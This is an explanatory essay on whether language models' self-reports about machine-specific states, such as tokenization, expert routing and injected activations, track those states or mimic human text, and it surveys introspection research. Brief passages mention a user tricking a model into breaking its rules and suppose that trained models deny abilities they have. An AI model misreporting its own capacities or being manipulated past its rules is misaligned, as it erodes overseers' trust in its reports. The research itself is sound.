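# Language models' self-reports about states that humans do not have

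## Why might a language model's self-report be mimicry?

In research on language models, a self-report is a statement that a model makes about its own state, process or disposition. Chatbots readily make such statements when asked how they worked out a sum or whether they are sure of an answer. These statements are difficult to use as evidence because language models learn to write from human text, which is full of people describing their inner lives. A model's statement about itself may therefore resemble what a person would write without depending on anything inside the model. This concern is called the mimicry worry.

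One response is to ask about machine-specific states, which no human author has been in and so could not have described from experience. For example, language models take in text as numbered fragments, reach a limit on how much text they can take in when a conversation grows too long, continue replies that somebody else began, and have habits that a developer instilled through brief further training. If a model accurately reports such a state, it cannot simply be repeating what some person wrote about having been in it. The question is whether these reports track the states they describe. An accurate report would not settle whether there is anything it is like to be in those states.

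### How a language model writes

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model receives "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to every other word. To produce an answer, the software repeatedly picks a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

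The units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program splits the text into tokens before the network runs. Common English words usually stay whole, but the 12 words in the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy become 27 tokens. The software then replaces each token with an index number, and each index number with an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that training has adjusted to represent the token's meaning. The network receives only these lists, never the letters.

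The lists then go up through a stack of layers. Each token has its own column in the stack, and each layer does arithmetic on the numbers in the column and passes the result to the layer above. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, and researchers usually mean these when they refer to a model's internal state. The weights are separate numbers that stay fixed after training. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt changes the activations but not the weights, so whatever a model learns during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends.

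The columns also exchange information through attention, which in each layer lets the column for the current token draw on the columns of earlier ones. The lecture slides *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024) describe three roles. The current token supplies a query. Each earlier token supplies a key, which the layer compares with the query, and a value, which the layer uses to compute its output. The layer computes a weighted sum Σ aⱼvⱼ over the current and earlier tokens j, where vⱼ is the value at token j. The weight aⱼ is proportional to exp(q · kⱼ / √d), where q is the query, kⱼ is the key at token j and d is the length of the query and key lists. The better a token's key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the sum. In the phrase "as she got some expert opinions on the damage to her home", one attention component links "her" back to "she".

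Attention matters for self-reports because it lets a model draw on its earlier activations as well as its earlier text. Suppose a model has just answered "Paris" and a user asks how close "Lyon" came to being the answer. The word "Paris" contains no information about Lyon, but the activations that produced it may well contain some, and the model can draw on them when it generates later tokens. The architecture makes this possible, but whether a given model does it is an empirical question. Access is also limited because each layer reads earlier tokens' activations only at its own level. The low layers at one token therefore can't use what a high layer computed at the previous token, unless it shows up in the token that the model wrote.

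All of this happens within the context window, the limited stretch of tokens that a model can take into account at once. Current models have context windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens or more.

### How it comes to speak as an assistant

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right token more likely. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer requests. When researchers asked an early base model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about gravity.

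Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on sample requests with good responses, then on pairs of replies in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and then on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. These are forms of fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. The set can be far smaller than the pretraining data. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) reports about 0.6 billion tokens of sample dialogues and 4 trillion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers published the data and the intermediate stages.

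Those dialogues nonetheless strongly affect how a model describes itself. Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in several training sets. It never occurs in the Pile, an older pretraining collection, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer one. In the dialogues that developers chose for OLMo 2, it occurs between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion. The base model could already write stories in which a chatbot talks about itself, but after post-training it writes as the chatbot.

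A language model processes a conversation with an assistant as a single sequence of tokens, with markers that show whose turn it is. The model's reply is whatever follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and somebody else can write the first part of it. Text supplied this way, as if the model had written it, is called a prefill. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains to software developers that the model continues from where the prefill ends. One of Anthropic's examples is a self-report. The user asks for a favourite colour, and the prefill has the assistant disclaim any favourite and then add "if I had to pick, it would be green because", so the model has to give reasons for a preference that somebody else typed.

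Prefilling is less widely available than it used to be. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to the software company Agno's release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* lists DeepSeek and Mistral among the developers that offer it.

### The mimicry argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober state the worry most carefully in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (*Philosophers' Imprint*, 2026). They write about consciousness, but their mimicry argument also applies to self-reports with one substitution.

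The argument starts with an example of mimicry in butterflies. The monarch is toxic, and predators that know its wing pattern avoid it. The viceroy has evolved a similar pattern, and the same predators avoid it too. Mimicry involves an original (the monarch), a mimic (the viceroy) and a receiver (the predator). Biologists call the original the "model", which is confusing in a discussion of language models. S1 is the original's visible trait (the monarch's wing pattern), F is the further feature that S1 normally indicates (toxicity), and S2 is the mimic's matching visible trait (the viceroy's wing pattern).

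This counts as mimicry because of why the mimic has S2. The viceroy has its pattern because the pattern resembles the monarch's, which predators treat as a sign of poison. The viceroy's own toxicity, if it has any, is not part of that explanation, so an observer who knows the history can no longer infer F from S2. Someone who follows another person's steps across a stream to keep dry is simply copying, because no receiver's reaction explains the resemblance. Mimicry does not require the receiver to be fooled, since parrot owners do not mistake the parrot for a person.

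Their simplest artificial case is a child's toy that plays the word "hello" when someone switches it on. S1 and S2 are both the sound, F is an intention to greet, and the receiver is the child. The toy makes that sound because its designer knew how English-speaking children would hear it, and nobody concludes that the toy meant to greet anyone.

Schwitzgebel and Pober hold that large language models have the same structure on a much larger scale. Pretraining selects only for likeness to human text, strengthening patterns that match it and weakening patterns that do not. They conclude that a model's outputs would have been different if the human texts had been different, even in an unchanged world, and would have been the same if only the world had been different. A chatbot names Sacramento as the capital of California because people have written that it is, and it does so for readers who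 will take the sentence as meaningful.

The argument's first premise is that, in cases of mimicry, S2 is not normally sufficient grounds to infer F. Its second is that an important range of AI systems are consciousness mimics, meaning that mimicry of this kind best explains their outward signs of consciousness. It concludes that nobody can infer consciousness in those systems from behaviour that would indicate it in a human. The same reasoning applies to self-reports if F is the state that the report describes. The sentence "I'm not sure about this" normally indicates doubt when a person writes it, but when a pure mimic produces it, it indicates that people write such things in such contexts.

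The mimicry argument blocks the inference from a self-report to the state it describes, but it doesn't show that the state is absent. A viceroy butterfly, which mimics the monarch's warning colours, might happen to be toxic to some predator. It might even have become toxic as a means of mimicry, if the easiest way to grow monarch colours involved making a poison. Schwitzgebel and Pober likewise allow that language models might sometimes succeed at mimicry by acquiring internal states that resemble human ones. *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel 2026) offers the comparison of a zoo whose keepers care only about displaying something that looks like a zebra. A visitor who learns this should stop relying on the stripes and look for another kind of evidence, since the animal may be a zebra or a painted mule.

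Schwitzgebel and Pober concede that post-training complicates the argument for current assistants, which are no longer pure mimics because developers also reward correct answers and successful actions. They still think that patterns from pretraining are the main reason why the outputs look as they do. This judgement is open to dispute, and it gets more so as developers devote more of their training to tasks with checkable answers. Schwitzgebel and Pober's (2024) preprint of the same title has the same three-line argument but says less about training. It also extends the argument to sentences found in no training text, in a passage that the published paper leaves out.

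A grader can check whether Sacramento is the capital of California, but Šekrst observes that nobody in post-training looks at the model's internal states when deciding which replies to reward. A statement about those states is therefore rewarded for sounding right to the developer. Post-training can then replace self-descriptions borrowed from humans with an approved formula that is no better connected to the model's internal states. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial of consciousness provides as little evidence as a trained affirmation. One possible remedy is to train models on questions about themselves that have verifiable answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this idea to Perez and Long and describes the field as a long way from achieving it.

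In Šekrst's experiments, a model's self-description depended almost entirely on the wording of the request. Šekrst gave each prompt 25 times to the finished OLMo 2 assistant. Asked "Are you conscious?", it answered no 23 times. Told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes 19 times. Told to answer in one word without hedging, it answered no 15 times and yes 9 times. When asked for a diary entry "as yourself", it described a human day in 24 of 25 cases, with birdsong on waking, walks by a river and a jog through the park. The diaries are a very clear case of self-description copied from human writing. But the model has only about a billion parameters, and Šekrst leaves open whether a large commercial assistant with far more post-training would do the same.

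A self-report that changes with circumstances may still be mimicry. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work in which anxiety-inducing prompts raised models' scores on anxiety questionnaires and relaxation prompts partly lowered them again. The scores could change this way because the reports track an internal state, or because the model has learned which answers go with which kinds of text, since the upsetting passage still precedes the questionnaire. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to change the state without changing the text.

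A self-report made in borrowed words is not necessarily mimicry. Schwitzgebel and Pober mention Alex, a grey parrot who would say "four corner paper" in the presence of square pieces of paper. Alex got the phrase from people and was using the same capacities that parrots use for mimicry, but they count it as a true signal because it was connected to the paper.

### Lindsey's four criteria

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the most useful account so far of how a model's self-report would need to be connected to the state it describes. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, starts from the worry that the training data contain demonstrations of introspection, which give models "a playbook for acting like introspective agents" whether or not they are. By Lindsey's definition, a model shows introspective awareness if its description of some aspect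 of its internal state meets four criteria.

The first requirement for a self-report is accuracy, which means only that the description is true. A self-report is inaccurate if the model reports knowledge it lacks, or if it describes the schoolbook method when asked how it added two numbers but its network did something else. A confabulation is a fluent account of one's own state or reasons that is not based on them, and many confabulations are false.

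Even a mimicked self-report can be true, so Lindsey requires grounding as well as accuracy. The description must causally depend on the state, so that a different state would change the description. This requirement is very close to Schwitzgebel and Pober's two counterfactuals. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is correct, but it may have learned the phrase in training without inspecting its own architecture. A network of another design would presumably write the same words after the same training. Accuracy alone therefore cannot rule out mimicry, because a mimic can be right whenever the human texts or the developer's script happen to be right. Lindsey tests grounding by concept injection, which changes the state directly by adding a pattern that represents a chosen concept to the model's activations.

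Internality requires that the state influence the description inside the model, not through text that the model can read back. In Lindsey's example of a failure, a user tricks a model into breaking its rules, and the model notices this from the strangeness of its own earlier replies. Its report is accurate and also grounded, since without the trick the replies would have been ordinary and the report would have been different. But anyone with the transcript could have made the same diagnosis. Such a report is not mimicry but still falls short of introspection. In practice it is easy to mistake for introspection, because a model's past output is nearly always in its context window.

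Lindsey's remaining criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to have internally represented the fact about its own state before or while reporting it. An experimenter could stimulate the neurons that push a model towards the word "love" and then ask what it is thinking about. The model would begin with "I am thinking about", as almost any reply would, and the push would then supply "love". The sentence would be accurate and grounded, and the influence would be internal, but the model need not have represented a thought about love as a thought until the sentence was finished.

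This last criterion is the most demanding of the four, and Lindsey does not claim to have shown directly that any model meets it. It matters less than grounding and internality for whether reports track states, since a report that fails only this criterion still carries information about the model's internal states. Lindsey tests it indirectly, by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. Pushing the model's activations towards "love" does not by itself produce a "yes", so some further step has to connect the two. The "yes" is informative only if the same model answers "no" when nobody has altered its activations.

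## Why would an accurate report of a state humans lack count for more?

No single author states the whole argument for studying machine-specific states. Schwitzgebel and Pober supply the worry that it answers, and Lindsey supplies the requirements of grounding and internality. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, comes nearest to joining them. Put together, with S standing for some machine-specific state, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

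1. If a model only copies, its reports of S depend on the text it learned from and the text in front of it, and on nothing else.
2. No human author has been in S, so none of that human text describes S from experience.
3. The model reports S more often when S is present than when S is absent.
4. Neither the training text nor the text in front of the model gives away whether S is present on this occasion.
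5. Therefore copying does not explain the model's accuracy, and the likeliest explanation is that its reports depend on S.

Whether the argument succeeds depends mainly on premise 4. Premise 1 defines copying, premise 2 is close to true by definition, and an experimenter can measure whether premise 3 holds. Premise 4, that there are no clues, is hard to establish, and many experiments turn out to have contained a clue.

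The conclusion does not strictly depend on premise 2. Suppose an experimenter could put a model into a state resembling sadness without changing the text, and the model reported sadness only then. Copying wouldn't explain that report either. In practice, sadness is a harder case because a model can learn from human text which passages call for "I feel sad", as with the anxiety questionnaires. Human text contains far less about when to report S. Choosing a machine-specific state therefore makes premise 4 easier to satisfy, but experimenters still have to check that it holds.

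### Three senses of "no precedent"

Someone who says a model's report has no precedent in human writing might mean that the state is new, that the words are new, or that no one has used those words on such an occasion before.

An accurate report of a state humans lack is weaker evidence than it looks. A model can learn to say "I read tokens" from any textbook on language models, just as it can learn to call itself a transformer. The sentence is also true in every conversation, so a model can repeat it from memory and always be right. Sotala (2025) points out in *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* that a model told it is an AI can also draw on the many science-fiction stories in which AIs describe their inner lives.

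New wording counts for even less, because most long sentences are new and a model can produce one by filling a familiar template with fresh content. Some of the most informative answers a model could give use only familiar words, such as "yes", "no" or "the third sentence".

An accurate report of a state humans lack counts for more mainly because the model has to apply familiar words to a new kind of state. The words in "this reply was altered just now" are ordinary, and people say much the same about edited documents. But the sentence is true of only some replies, and a model that had memorised everything published about language models would still have to find out whether it was true of a particular one.

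Geiping's main example has this property. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. Geiping asks the model which expert a given layer ranked highest for a given word in the conversation. One of the models has 256 experts per layer, so a blind guess is right one time in 256. Published papers explain what a router does, but they don't record which expert this version of the model chose for "cat" in this sentence. The word itself can still be a clue, because a router may tend to send the same word to the same expert. Geiping therefore kept a running table of the most common answer for each word and layer, and gave only a tenth of the usual weight to training examples that the table got right.

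After training on such questions, Geiping's models could name experts, likely next tokens and several other internal quantities, though they apparently could not learn what share of the routing weight the leading expert had received. When a correct answer changed during training because the weights had changed, the models mostly gave the current answer. In a harder test, the same text ran alone or in a batch, which can flip a close routing decision through tiny rounding differences. The models named one of the two nearly tied experts but could only guess which one the router had picked. When Geiping overrode the router directly, the models from the final training stage still scored above chance, except where a random expert had replaced the top one. The models therefore track their internal states, but only coarsely, and because they were trained to do so, we can infer little from these results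 about what models report without such training.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examine experiments where the pairing is not new. Earlier researchers had scored sentences by a model's own activations, turned the scores into labels, shown the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label another. They took success as a sign that models monitor their activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did just as well. When they changed the labels so that the ordinary meaning of the task no longer indicated the answer, the models' accuracy fell closer to chance. The models had apparently been relying on familiar associations between sentences and labels.

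An experimenter can also pair a human state with a new way of reporting it. Ackerman's *Introspection in LLMs* describes a game in which a model sees a question and either answers it, gaining or losing a point, or passes. The model announces its choice with an arbitrary symbol. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should pass on the questions it would get wrong. People often write about being unsure, but no training text links that uncertainty to the game's symbol. Ackerman chose this design to stop models from answering by recalling introspective writing. Ackerman concedes that a model might still solve any one such game from memory, so the method needs a variety of games.

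### A worked example

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a model's "yes" supports the claim that state S is present. It is the probability of "yes" when S is present divided by the probability of "yes" when S is absent. The figures below are invented.

| Invented model | Says "yes" when S is present | Says "yes" when S is absent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, and is cautious | 10% | 10% | 1 |
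| Copies, and is agreeable | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Tracks S, but often misses it | 20% | 1% | 20 |

If premise 4 holds, a model that only copies cannot distinguish trials with S from trials without it, so it answers "yes" equally often in both. The agreeable copier answers "yes" in nine out of ten trials with S, but also in nine out of ten without it. The tracking model misses S four times out of five, but only its "yes" is evidence that S is present.

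Multiplying the ratio by the odds that S is present, as estimated before the model answers, gives the odds after the answer. If S is present on half the trials, the odds start at 1 to 1, and a "yes" from the tracking model raises them to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. A "no" has a ratio of 0.80/0.99, or about 0.81, and lowers the probability only to 45%. But if S is present on only one trial in a hundred, a "yes" from the same model leaves the probability at about 17%, so most of its positive reports would be false alarms.

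Whether a model tracks S at all is a separate question, and answering it takes many trials. Suppose the model says "yes" on 20 of 100 present trials and 1 of 100 absent trials. Luck is a poor explanation, because if those 21 answers had fallen at random among the 200 trials, at least 20 would land on present trials only about four times in a million. The ratio of the two "yes" rates is much less certain, because it depends on a single false positive. Two more would have cut it from 20 to under 7. An experiment with few absent trials can't establish a high ratio, however many present trials it includes.

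The score also depends on what happens in the trials where the state is absent. A model that says "yes" to anything odd would score well if nothing odd happened in those trials, but badly if something else odd did. Singh and colleagues raise this objection to experiments on altered activations, since the models they tested did not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a manipulation of the prompt.

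*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) provides a real case with a ratio close to 1. The paper injected a pattern it calls a pain state into a model's activations. The state changed the model's behaviour and could still be decoded at the point where the model forms its answer. The model could also be trained to name the state without error. Without that training, no way of asking produced more reports of the state than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Human writing often describes pain, so the model did not lack words for it. The result also shows that a ratio of 1 is not evidence that the state is missing.

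A high likelihood ratio is evidence that a report tracks a state, but not evidence about whether the model experiences anything. A smoke alarm has a high likelihood ratio for smoke, and that is no reason to think it smells the smoke. The ratio doesn't even establish introspection in the strong sense used by Singh and colleagues, in which one process in a system takes another of its processes as its object. They give the example of a model labelling the sentiment of a review. Its answer depends on its activations, as it must in any task, but nobody describes the model as inspecting its own representation of sentiment. Ackerman is more willing to connect introspection with experience, arguing that a thought like "I believe that X" is hard to imagine without some awareness of it. But that is a point about what people can imagine, and applying it to a language model would require a further argument.

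In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) propose a similar-looking ratio, but it compares two models, while the table compares two conditions of the same model. They would train one model on ordinary factual questions plus questions about itself, and a control model on the factual questions plus matched questions that need no introspection. For example, the first model might learn to answer "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" and the control the same question without "your". They would then divide the first model's probability of claiming, say, consciousness by the control's. A result above 1 would suggest that introspective evidence had moved the answer towards yes. It could not show that the answer was right, because nobody knows whether either model is conscious.

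### Other ways to get the right answer

The most familiar alternative to tracking is that the model reuses a human template, a pattern of talk about inner life. Sotala was once sure that this explained everything chatbots said about their experiences. A memorable example was LaMDA, a Google chatbot that the engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe was conscious. The writer Peter Watts noticed that LaMDA claimed to have exactly the emotions humans have and to meditate, though it had no equivalent of the brain structures people use for meditation. Small differences between brains make people's experiences differ, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if a completely different kind of system had the same experiences as humans. Sotala calls this the "Implausible Convergence".

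Sotala's point also supports giving more weight to reports of machine-specific states, because a report that differs from human reports where the machine differs from humans avoids Sotala's suspicion. But a report isn't more credible just because it is strange, since a model can copy a fictional robot as easily as a person.

Sotala has since become less certain that models are making everything up. A match with human language is less suspicious when the claim is general. In one example, Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, goes along with a romantic scene, then refuses to continue, explaining that it "got uncomfortable with the more detailed physical description". Sotala suggests that some internal feature responded to the physical detail and caused the refusal, in which case "uncomfortable" fairly describes what that feature does. That may be so, but the text of the scene had also changed. Anyone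 reading it could have given the same explanation, so the example fails premise 4.

The second rival explanation is that the model learned the answer from published descriptions of language models, which is possible for any question whose answer stays the same from one conversation to the next. Perez and Long would ideally remove passages from the training text that describe the capabilities or architecture of the model or of similar models. For reports of consciousness, they consider removing whole topics, which they admit could leave a model unable to discuss those topics coherently and would probably make it worse overall. Robert Long had described the same difficulty in a 2023 paper on introspection in language models. According to *Summary: Introspective Capabilities in LLMs* (2024), a digest of that paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a model needs enough text to understand a concept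 such as consciousness, but not so much that it can work out the expected answer from the text. Questions about a particular occasion largely avoid this trade-off, because developers can teach a model how routers work without telling it which expert its own router has just picked.

A model can also infer its state from visible text, including everything it has written so far. The clearest dispute about this concerns temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) dismisses one kind of self-report as mimicry but accepts another as minimal introspection, in which the model judges its temperature by reasoning about the style of text it has just written. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues) counts a process as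 introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to a third party using the same amount of computation or less. In its experiments on temperature, models could seem to pass the minimal test while failing this one, since high-temperature text tends to be erratic and a human reader can spot it too. Such a report may well track the temperature, but it does so through the text, so it lacks internality.

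Song and colleagues have good reason to mention the amount of computation involved. Singh and colleagues state the requirement using mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. If t is the input text, h(t) the activations it produces and y the correct answer, then I(t; y) should be low and I(h(t); y) should be high. An ordinary run of a model can't meet this condition if the condition is read literally. The text and the weights together determine the activations, apart from rounding effects, so anyone who can run the model can recover from the text whatever the activations contain. "Low" therefore has to mean something like "hard to work out without running the model".

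An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing the activations directly. The text is then identical on present and absent trials, so it doesn't reveal which is which. For example, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) held the visible text fixed, altered the hidden states at different positions, and checked whether the model's answer followed the position of the change.

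The remaining rival explanation is response bias, a general tendency to say "yes" or "no". A constant bias cancels out, as the two copiers in the table show, but it can hide the fact that a model's reports track its state. Shiller observes in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* that the models in Lindsey's experiments almost never claimed interference when there was none. This might reflect a basic tendency not to report tampering. Developers could have reason to instil one if a model is easier to persuade to break its rules once it believes somebody has altered it. Sotala reports a similar suspicion among heavy users of these models, that training them not to claim consciousness has also taught them to deny abilities they have.

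Bias can also produce a ratio above 1 when the manipulation itself changes the bias. Suppose a model has learned to say "no" to questions about tampering, and almost any disturbance to its activations weakens this habit. It would then say "yes" more often on the trials with tampering, without having detected what was done to it. Asking what the change was or where it occurred is a better test, because a general push towards "yes" does not favour the correct answer.

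Shiller adds another possibility, that a model may predict its own behaviour correctly without examining its beliefs. A model asked whether it would agree that Lincoln was the 14th US president can answer correctly just by thinking about Lincoln, because the same stored fact produces both the prediction and the behaviour. This common-cause explanation is a difficulty for studies of self-prediction such as Binder and colleagues' *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, which tests whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does.

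### Would training make tracking likely?

Shiller argues more broadly that there was never much reason to expect language models to introspect. In pretraining, they predict text written by others, so a good model of the author is more useful than a good model of themselves. Training that rewards helpfulness favours knowing what users like. Training on problems with checkable answers might reward some self-monitoring, but a model can usually find errors in its reasoning by rereading it.

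This lowers the starting odds on tracking, so a sceptic should want more evidence. But plain copying still predicts a ratio of 1, however unlikely tracking seemed beforehand, so the sceptic has to appeal to other explanations, particularly mechanisms that respond to S without introspection. Shiller mostly argues this way, and concludes that no existing experiment clearly demonstrates introspection in any model.

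Shiller also doubts that a model has any reason to connect its internal states with the word "I". Other people wrote most of the first-person text in its training data. When a model predicts the next message in a Reddit thread where a user describes introspecting, its own states are irrelevant, and a conversation between a user and an assistant has much the same form. A model could therefore have usable information about its states and never include it in the assistant's replies. The pain experiment is consistent with this, since the state was present and decodable but the model didn't report it until it learned to name it.

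Deliberate training might change that, and Shiller agrees that it could work. Long, like Perez and Long, would start with checkable questions about the model itself and then ask questions that nobody can check. Several of Perez and Long's suggested training questions concern machine-specific states, such as whether the model has a neuron for a given feature or which part of the input most influenced its answer. They would leave whole categories of question out of training to test whether the skill generalizes. They intend the checkable questions to prepare the model for questions about pain, desire and consciousness.

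Geiping doubts that answering checkable questions is the same kind of task as answering questions about pain and desire. The checkable questions are about states that exist whether or not the model reports them, and an observer with full access could verify the answers. Questions about pain and desire have no such independent check. After training on routing questions, Geiping's model made fewer claims to human attributes, such as having a head to scratch, and did slightly better on some questions about its own hypothetical outputs. Perez and Long might hope for changes in this direction, but these were modest, and measures of honesty and truthfulness barely changed.

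Shiller expects that learning to report one machine-specific state would help a model little even in reporting another. Attention works through many separate components, and training some of them to detect one kind of internal fact does not train the others to detect a different kind. If that is right, a model could reliably report that somebody had altered its activations but be unable to report how many tokens it had just read, so each state needs its own test.

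## Can a model report how its text is cut into tokens?

A tokenizer is the program that cuts a model's text into tokens. People don't read this way, so having input cut into tokens is a machine-specific state, and every model is always in it. A model's answers about its tokens are easy to check, because anyone with the tokenizer can see where the cuts fall. But a model may have learned from published text where the cuts usually fall, so a correct answer may not come from access to its own state.

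### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, a data compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to split words. The procedure starts from single characters and counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a large body of text. It joins the most frequent pair into a new token, then repeats both steps. It never joins characters across a word boundary.

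Suppose the text consists of "berry" six times, "cherry" three times, "her" twice and "dry" once.

1. "e" and "r" are neighbours 11 times, more than any other pair, so "er" becomes a token.
2. "r" and "y" are now neighbours 10 times, so "ry" becomes a token.
3. "er" and "ry" are neighbours 9 times, which gives "erry".
4. "b" and "erry" are neighbours 6 times, which gives "berry".

After four rounds "berry" is a single token, while "cherry" is still c + h + erry. To cut new text, the tokenizer applies the same joins in the same order, so "cry", which the original text did not contain, becomes c + ry. Real vocabularies typically have 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*).

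GPT-4's tokenizer, cl100k_base, cuts "strawberry" into str + aw + berry. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) gives this example and lists variants of the word with different capitals, spaces and punctuation marks, which use 22 different tokens between them. Tokenizers also differ. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes 4 tokens in one model and 9 in another.

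### Why models miscount letters

A model never receives letters, so it has to use other text, such as passages where people spell words out, to learn that "berry" has two r's. Models learn a lot of spelling this way. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that models learn how their tokens are spelled but fail at many manipulations of the characters.

The best-known failure is miscounting the r's in "strawberry". Even the largest models used to answer two. Many later models get it right, but Rabe and colleagues found that recent models still made mistakes on small variants of the question.

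Models have trouble counting letters only partly because tokens hide the letters from them. Rabe and colleagues trained two small models on the same data and added spelling information to the embeddings of one. This raised accuracy at counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, but neither model could reverse a single word. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave an existing Llama model with 8 billion parameters its input one character at a time. Its accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, so about four-fifths of the errors remained. Counting itself seems to be difficult for these models.

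When a user points out that a model has miscounted the letters in a word and the model blames tokenization, that explanation is a self-report, while the miscount is only a mistake about the word. The explanation is often at least partly right, but it is also common on the web, so a model can repeat it without any information about what caused this particular mistake. The Llama model that miscounted letters it had received one by one could have given the same explanation, and it would have been false.

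### Counting and predicting tokens

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. In one task, models had to say how many tokens a text contains. They did poorly, though they could count words. Laine and colleagues had expected the task to be difficult. A model receives information about each token's position, but that information may not be available in the later layers, or a question in ordinary language may not retrieve it.

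It is also unclear what the dataset as a whole measures. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that scores on it correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A model might therefore score higher simply because it is more capable.

A search found no results on the two token tasks for models released in 2025 or 2026, so the recent evidence comes from related tests. *Ways training incentivizes and disincentivizes introspection in LLMs*, a forum post, describes the most direct one, an informal test that asked several models how many tokens a sentence contained. The models gave plausible numbers that were occasionally right by chance. The post suggests that a model probably has the correct number internally, but that training has taught it to answer such questions the way its training text would. A commenter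 doubts this, because training a model to stay within a token budget would reward estimates to the nearest few hundred, and hardly anything else in training would reward an exact count. The commenter compares this to the blind spot in human vision, a hole in the visual field that people don't notice. The commenter also proposes looking inside a model for features that represent token counts, and guesses that they would appear in some early layers but be mostly absent where the model handles questions about itself.

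A roughly correct count is poor evidence of tracking, because a model can estimate the number of tokens from the length of the text. An exact count is better evidence, but not conclusive. Several leading developers have published their tokenizers, including the order of the joins, to make their billing transparent, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025). A model that had learned the joins and their order could in principle work out the cuts from the spelling, as a person could.

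A change of tokenizer makes recall easier to detect. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer in April 2026. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, ran one long prompt through Anthropic's counting tool and got 7,335 tokens for the new model and 5,039 for its predecessor. Anything written about Claude's tokens before the release describes the old tokenizer. If Opus 4.7 gave counts close to the old totals, that would suggest recall, but older public text would not explain counts close to the new ones. Nobody seems to have tried this. Correct counts would be easy to get even if a developer didn't publish its tokenizer. Willison describes how an outsider concluded that GPT-6 probably uses the same tokenizer as GPT-5, after the same set of texts came to 44,794 tokens on seven GPT models.

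Predicting tokens has a different weakness. A model can say what the first word of its answer would be by doing whatever it would do to answer, so the same process could produce both the prediction and the answer. Shiller raised this common-cause explanation about self-prediction. Asking for the first token is a little more demanding, because a GPT-4 model whose answer is "strawberry" would have to say "str".

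The closest recent experiment, in *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), deliberately used words instead of tokens. It asked ten models to name the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in an answer they had not yet written, without reasoning beforehand. The models were right between 38% and 60% of the time. Across all the paper's tasks, a model generally predicted its own behaviour better than other models predicted it.

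*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) ran a similar test and got a negative result. It gave models the start of a text and two possible next words, asked which was better, and compared the answers with the probabilities that the models assigned to the two words. Geiping's models could name their likely next tokens, but only after training on such questions. All three experiments concern what a model is about to write, not how the tokenizer cut the text it has read.

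Another benchmark, *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), measures "token awareness", but the term is misleading here because its "tokens" are words and characters, which people can see as well. The best model, OpenAI's o3, averaged 65.6% over all the tasks, against 89.2% for people. These results don't show whether models can report how a tokenizer cut their text.

### Glitch tokens

Models have given well-documented false reports about a few tokens. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) described strings that made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models behave very strangely. The most famous is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front. When users asked ChatGPT to repeat it, ChatGPT answered "distribute".

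The usual explanation is that the string was common in the text used to build the tokenizer but rare in the text used to train the model. It therefore got its own token, but training barely adjusted that token's embedding. When the token came up, the model received a list of numbers that it had never learned to interpret.

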